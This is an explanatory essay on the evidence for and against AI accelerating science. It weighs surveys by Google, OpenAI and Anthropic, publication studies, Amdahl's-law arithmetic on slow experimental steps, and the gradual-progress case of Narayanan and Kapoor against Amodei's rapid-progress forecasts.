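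Sun and colleagues also propose a way to predict whether AI will broaden research, by comparing how many times it multiplies the chance of success on familiar and unfamiliar problems. If a prediction raises the chance of solving a familiar protein from 50% to 60%, and the chance for an unfamiliar one from 5% to 15%, it multiplies the first by 1.2 and the second by 3. The unfamiliar protein is still the riskier choice, but AI has made it relatively more attractive. A tool that helps most where data are already plentiful would have the opposite effect.

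### Hours saved and ideas waiting for a test

AlphaFold does one job, so its effects are weak evidence about general models. The broadest survey on general models is part of the Google study by Codreanu and colleagues, who asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about all the AI they use. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), those who reported a net time saving gained just under seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research.

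Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would mean doing 40 hours' work in 33, a gain of about 21%. The gain in finished research could be much smaller, because the time saved may not be in the step that limits the project. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

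A growing backlog is not necessarily bad. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year may do better choosing from 100 than from 20, provided it can tell which ideas are good. But AI agents were poor at ranking experiments in *LabBench*, which suggests that current models may not help much with that choice. The scientists in Google's survey also reported a shift towards safer questions.

Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

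### What ChatGPT's users report and expect

In November 2026, Liao, Shan and Chatterji published *Science at the Frontier*, a study of 1,819 academic scientists on an OpenAI plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI or are paid by it. They analysed about 580,000 scientific messages from August and September 2026. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked the AI to carry out research alone from start to finish in only 0.4% of messages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). After about a third of requests, scientists came back to ask for clarification, checking or revision.

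These records show what scientists asked for, but not whether the AI helped. The same is true of most usage data, including the 207,000 sessions in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026).

OpenAI's team relied on a survey of 251 of the scientists to estimate productivity gains. On average, the scientists estimated that the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s coverage, reports that the gain was largest for coding, at nearly three times. About 45% said that having to check or correct AI's answers limited the value of those answers.

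Making some tasks 1.9 times faster speeds up a whole project by much less. If those tasks take up 40% of a project and the rest is laboratory work at its old pace, the project takes about 19% less time.

The survey also asked the scientists to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Almost all (97.6%) expected AI to bring it forward, and 72% expected it to come at least three years sooner. These answers are weak evidence about the pace of research so far, because they are forecasts and because they come from people who had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then agreed to answer questions about AI.

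### What self-reports cannot show

In 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, allowing AI on some tasks and not on others. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer. The tools in that trial are long out of date, and current ones may well save programmers a lot of time. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In Xu's article, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objects to OpenAI's survey because self-estimates are unreliable, and adds that AI enthusiasts are especially poor judges of their own productivity.

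Even an accurate count of the hours AI saves would not show how scientists use them. A biologist who saves a day a week might run a better experiment, write another minor paper or work less. Liao says no one yet knows how many of AI's ideas end up in published papers, or what effect they have there.

OpenAI could easily have collected better evidence. According to EconoTimes, it planned to give out 50,000 new places on its research plan from 23 November, first come, first served. If it had chosen applicants by lottery instead, economists could have compared the later work of those who got a place with that of equally keen applicants who did not.

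### More papers on a narrower range of topics

Publication records offer evidence that doesn't depend on researchers' own estimates. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans analyzed 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI in their research. Scientists who did such research published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers without AI.

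Software represents each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The range is how widely a sample of papers spreads out in that space.

The study can show that AI use, high output and a narrower range go together across a very large body of research, but not that AI tripled anyone's output. Ambitious scientists and rich laboratories may have taken up AI earlier, and they would have published more anyway. If a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one AI paper, part of the gap could also arise because scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify. For example, if 5% of all papers used AI at random, a scientist with two papers would have about a 10% chance of having written at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 20 papers would have a 64% chance. AI users would then have more papers on average even if AI had no effect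 on their output.

The narrower range of topics is open to a similar doubt. Papers that share any method, such as a particular type of microscope, will probably cover fewer topics than papers that use every method. AI also works best where data are plentiful, so its users concentrate in those areas. The AlphaFold studies are better designed to test whether those users would otherwise have studied something more unusual. The *Nature* data also go back decades, so most of the AI in them is older machine learning rather than chatbots or agents.

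### From papers and hours to discoveries

None of these studies counts confirmed discoveries. Counts of experimental protein structures come closest, because the archive's staff can check the measurements behind each one. The yearly number of these structures hardly changed up to early 2024, and the archive's growth since then shows no sign of a doubling. AlphaFold has changed which proteins biologists write about and how they work out structures, but no one has measured a change in how many they work out.

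Such counts can understate the most valuable results. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold led the team to Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. Experiments then supported the idea that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that recognises Bouncer. In the database Hill and Stein used, this discovery is one paper linked to eight proteins, and it counts no more than a routine paper with the same links.

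The studies also leave out the clearest case of faster discovery, the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026. In the laboratory sciences, any similar effect of this year's models would take longer to appear in the records. Researchers typically deposit a protein structure 11 months after collecting the data, and the archive typically releases it five months later. If a model suggested a successful experiment in autumn 2026, the resulting structure would probably become public in early 2028.

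## Forecasts of gradual and rapid progress

Surveys and publication records cover only AI's effects so far. To forecast the next ten years, forecasters must estimate what share of the work AI can speed up, by how much, and what will happen to the steps that stay slow.

### The arithmetic of slow steps

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 70 weeks of desk work (reading, planning, analysis and writing) and 30 weeks of experiments. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, that part takes 7 weeks. The experiments still take 30, so the whole project takes 37 weeks and is only 2.7 times as fast.

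In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about running programs on many processors. In the example, *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 10, so the result is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. If the desk work took no time at all, the experiments would still take 30 weeks, and the project could never be more than about 3.3 times as fast.

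Even if all the work before the first human trial took no time, the average drug development project would be only 1.5 times as fast.

Scientists can change the steps of a project, which the formula treats as a fixed sequence. Suppose the 30 weeks consist of ten three-week experiments. If AI predicts the results of five of them well enough that nobody needs to run them, the project takes 22 weeks and is 4.5 times as fast. If the team can also run the remaining five in two batches, the project takes 13 weeks and is 7.7 times as fast. A new instrument that gave each result in a day would save even more time. Teams can also reorder steps, as the makers of COVID-19 vaccines did.

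AI can also add work. If the scientists spend ten extra weeks checking its output, the 37-week project takes 47 weeks, and the gain falls from 2.7 times to 2.1.

### Where scientists use Claude

*AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Anthropic's study of how scientists use Claude, gives the most detailed scenarios by field. The study, led by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff, used a language model to match each of 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 to one of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the model picked the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, according to Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. The results for whole fields are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks.

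The team also estimated how well AI could do each task. A language model compared tasks in pairs, judging which suited AI better, and the team converted the results into chess-style ratings. Scientists mostly used Claude for highly rated tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the top fifth of tasks made up about twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of researchers' time, and four times as large a share on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks, hardly appeared.

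Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but made up less than 12% of sessions on either Claude or Claude Code. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses takes up 7.1% of the time and made up 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions. Yet the 528 scientists whom Anthropic surveyed ranked these two activities as the most important for their results. Much data gathering is physical, so its low share of sessions is unsurprising. The low share for ideas is harder to interpret, because a scientist may think of a hypothesis during a session that the classifier labels as data analysis, and some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas.

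The capability ratings were also higher for tasks better suited to reinforcement learning (practice with automatic scoring), with a correlation of 0.78, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). This supports the view that models improve fastest on tasks with checkable answers. But language models produced most of the study's measures, so part of the correlation may only reflect a model's tendency to rate the same tasks as easy for AI across measures.

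### Anthropic's three scenarios

The study then estimates how much more research the same budget could buy. It assumes a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30. The agent takes 0.2 hours to do an hour of a researcher's work, so that work costs $6 when the agent does it.

In the first scenario, all scientists use current AI for everything it can already do. The team estimated how much that is by converting survey answers about AI's role, from none to full automation, into shares of working time. AI would handle 27% to 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. In the second scenario, AI does 75% of the non-physical work, and in the third it does all of it. The table gives output as a multiple of the starting level, using figures from 新智元 and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

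| Field | Current AI, used everywhere | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | nearly 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

Economics reaches about six times its starting output in the second scenario and 15 to 16 times in the third. Biology and materials science gain about as much as chemistry in both scenarios. Medicine reaches two to three times its starting output in the second scenario. It would probably reach three to four times in the third, because physical work takes up roughly as much time in biomedical research as in chemistry.

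The arts gain least from current AI, at 1.35 times, even though they involve little physical work. Much of their work is interpretation, which AI does less well and is harder to train on because attempts are hard to score. Once AI can do all non-physical work, the arts also gain 15 to 16 times.

Physical work takes up about 38% to 41% of research time in agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, and about 4% in most other fields. If 40% of research time goes to physical work that AI does not speed up, and the mix of tasks stays the same, the gain is at most 2.5 times. Anthropic estimates a gain of three to four times, so it presumably assumes that scientists would change the mix, for instance by doing far more analysis for each experiment.

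The maximum of 16 is a ratio of prices: $95 divided by $6 is about 16. If AI cost half as much, the maximum would double. The figure means that a fixed budget would buy up to 16 times as much research, but any particular discovery would not necessarily come 16 times sooner.

The study also counts hours of work rather than elapsed time. A biologist may spend half an hour setting up cells that then need a week to grow, and only the half hour counts as work. In fields with long waits, projects could therefore speed up much less than the output figures suggest. However, robots could speed projects up by taking over some of the physical work, which the scenarios leave to people.

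Radar Digital notes that the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Both limitations probably make the gains look too large, especially in laboratory fields. The study rightly presents its results, including the figure of 16, as scenarios that depend on assumptions, not as forecasts.

The third scenario requires AI that can do all of a scientist's desk work, including choosing what to study. About 40% of the surveyed scientists expect AI to carry out entire research projects by 2030, and 64% expect it by 2035, while 16% think it will never happen. Most respondents work in life and health sciences and already use AI, so they know the constraints of laboratory work but may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

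### The case for gradual progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known case for gradual progress. It mainly argues that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, through a long process of adoption that better models alone cannot speed up.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and Narayanan's slides on it illustrate these stages with software. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor built on them is the innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals make simple apps with the editor, and goes further when people change their habits, for example by having software made just for them. Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in invention can take a long time to affect diffusion.

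In medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. Organisations have to change how they work, regulators need evidence, and developers can't collect experience faster than safety allows. A self-driving car company, for example, has to show that its cars are fairly safe before it can put many of them on public roads and learn from the results.

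Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods much better than they measure usefulness. The Oxford experiment supports this, since models that were good at naming conditions when tested alone did not help the public name them.

But some important uses may take less than "decades". ECMWF was using its own AI model for daily weather forecasts less than two years after GraphCast appeared in *Science*. Weather services already had the data, could check forecasts quickly and could fall back on older models. Few hospitals have these advantages, but the example suggests that the delay depends on how quickly users can find errors and how much they have to reorganise.

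After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found the model disappointing and took this as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two researchers reject that support, because their thesis does not depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 do little to refute the thesis, because the proofs are inventions and the thesis is mainly about what happens after something is invented.

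This makes the thesis hard to test. The guide responds to the complaint that it is "almost tautological" by saying that it still contrasts with the view that superintelligence will soon change everything. That is fair, but a thesis compatible with almost any model is little help in predicting how good models will be in 2030. The prediction about dangerous uses is easier to check. It will have been wrong if hospitals come to rely on AI for most diagnoses within ten years.

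In *Could AI slow science?*, another 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientists have published ever more papers without making correspondingly more progress, and that AI could widen this gap. A model that predicts well within a mistaken theory could even help the theory survive, much as astronomers once preserved the Earth-centred model of the planets by adding more circles to it. The argument is a useful warning against measuring progress by counting papers, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how large the effect would be.

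Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor object more to the word "normal" than to their individual arguments. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption in dangerous areas is slow, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. Both sides could be right, since a technology can spread slowly and still change human life more than any earlier technology.

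### The case for rapid progress

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) argues in detail for rapid progress in biology and medicine. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and is a former biologist, asks what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, control laboratory equipment through a computer and run as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

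Amodei expects such a system to achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years, which means going about ten times as fast. The essay does not ignore bottlenecks. It lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world, such as the time cells take to grow
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
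- the laws of physics

Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He suggests that greater intelligence might help physicists mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Amodei still expects a large speed-up because a few discoveries drive most of biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and many came years later than they could have. For example, the CRISPR system in bacteria had been known since the 1980s, but it took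 another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems that greater intelligence would speed up science, because part of its 25-year development was spent on groundwork. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but only in 2005 did they report that the pieces between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. To find the match, they needed sequences from many bacteria and viruses, and even a brilliant scientist in 1990 would have lacked most of these. Greater intelligence could have saved some of the remaining years, but it isn't clear how many.

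The formula also shows how much Amodei's forecast requires. If experiments take up 40% of a project's time, they would have to go at least four times as fast for the whole project to go ten times as fast, even if everything else took no time. Different teams working in parallel could avoid part of this problem, because many discoveries don't depend on each other. But ten times as many projects would need ten times as much laboratory work, unless AI chose experiments far better than scientists do now.

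The essay anticipates this objection by describing powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods, not as a tool for analysing existing data. Amodei thinks the limits are tight at first, but that intelligence gradually finds ways around most of them, for instance by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish. That is possible, and researchers have replaced slow methods before. But the best evidence on current models suggests otherwise, since agents in *LabBench* were worst at deciding which experiment to run first.

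Some people who expect rapid progress think Amodei concedes too much. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks. The commenter is right about the uncertainty, but that is not evidence that a faster way exists for any particular experiment, and a forecast requires an estimate of how likely that is.

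### Forecasts with dates

In 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, but that it could also take much longer. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, publicly available models meet part of his definition. They have proved famous open theorems and can work in large teams for days, but they don't yet surpass the best scientists in most fields. GPT-6 Astra earned only two thirds of the points on OpenAI's test of routine laboratory tasks. The early date was too optimistic, though the forecast was not wrong, because Amodei offered 2026 only as a possibility.

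In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic in clinical trials by the end of that year. Isomorphic missed that date. According to Dogum's list of events in drug discovery, in November 2026 the company was raising $5 billion, partly to move its drugs towards clinical trials, and reporting good preclinical results. A delay of a year or so is common in drug development and is not strong evidence against Isomorphic's methods. But the forecast was only about when testing would start, which a company controls much more than the result.

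It is too early to judge Amodei's later forecasts. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further off. A month later, Amodei was 90% confident that it would exist within ten years, according to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. The second forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2036.

Hassabis has brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. zeroshotpress' *The Science Acceleration* reports that he earlier estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he now expected it within two to three years, or by late 2029. These forecasts are about capability, so patients could still be waiting for new drugs even if AGI arrives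 on time.

The two sides' forecasts for medicine conflict. In a television interview in April 2025, Hassabis said that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. Dogum, who edits *Drug Discovery Online*, wrote in November 2026 that AI will not cure most diseases in the next ten years, because there is too much about biology "that even superintelligence cannot extrapolate".

Dogum's conclusion is safer, though trial times support it better than the argument about superintelligence does. The average drug takes about 10.5 years to go from its first trial in people to approval. On that timetable, a drug approved in November 2036 would have entered trials by spring 2026. Cures for most diseases were not in trials then, so Hassabis's forecast would require much faster trials as well as excellent AI.

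Forecasts for the economy differ widely even within one company, and allow for both gradual and rapid progress. In *How AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) describes three Anthropic scenarios. By January 2030, annual output would be 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one.

### Where the two sides disagree

Amodei accepts that experiments take time, that data are missing and that regulation slows progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models are improving quickly. According to daily.dev's summary of their guide, they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, because the two views make different assumptions about how technology changes society. Comparing the two sides step by step is more useful than looking for a compromise date.

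The forecasts differ first over how much of the work is slow. Anthropic estimates that physical tasks take up about 40% of research time, but that figure covers only laboratory science. Narayanan and Kapoor also count the work that follows a discovery, such as testing a product, training staff and changing rules. Their forecast of slow change and Amodei's forecast of fast discovery are therefore partly about different stages of the process. From the first idea to the patient, the slow share is well above 40%, as the drug timetable shows.

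They also disagree about how much people can shorten the slow part, and this affects the forecasts most. Amodei thinks much of the delay in clinical trials comes from bureaucracy and from testing drugs that barely work, since trials of drugs with large effects need fewer patients. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect it. For rentosertib, that could remove more than a year of recruitment, though each patient would still need a year of treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the delays are justified because people need time to find out whether something is safe. Trials have not become faster overall so far, which fits their view, but few drugs from recent AI systems have reached the stage where the speedup Amodei expects would show.

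The last disagreement is about whether AI will soon improve its own methods. Park reports that specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's scientists but accounted for 15.2% of the research sessions on Claude Code, so the people who build AI already use it far more than most scientists do. 新智元 cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude improved 1.9 times as fast over the past year as it had before, and that Claude was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. If these estimates are right, AI is already speeding up AI research considerably.

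Faster improvement of this kind may matter less for laboratory science than it seems. In the 100-week project, a model that makes desk work ten times faster cuts the total to 37 weeks, and even a perfect model would cut it only to 30. In mathematics, which is almost all desk work, the same improvement could make an enormous difference. Amodei likewise expects AI to keep getting smarter while other factors increasingly limit its effects.

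A better model would help laboratories more if it invented a faster measurement, predicted results well enough to replace experiments, or designed drugs whose effects showed up in small trials. AI research is not a very good test of whether a model can do these things. An Anthropic researcher quoted by 新智元 says its remaining bottlenecks are ideas and computing power. A company can add computing power by buying more chips, but a study of ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to age, however much the company spends.
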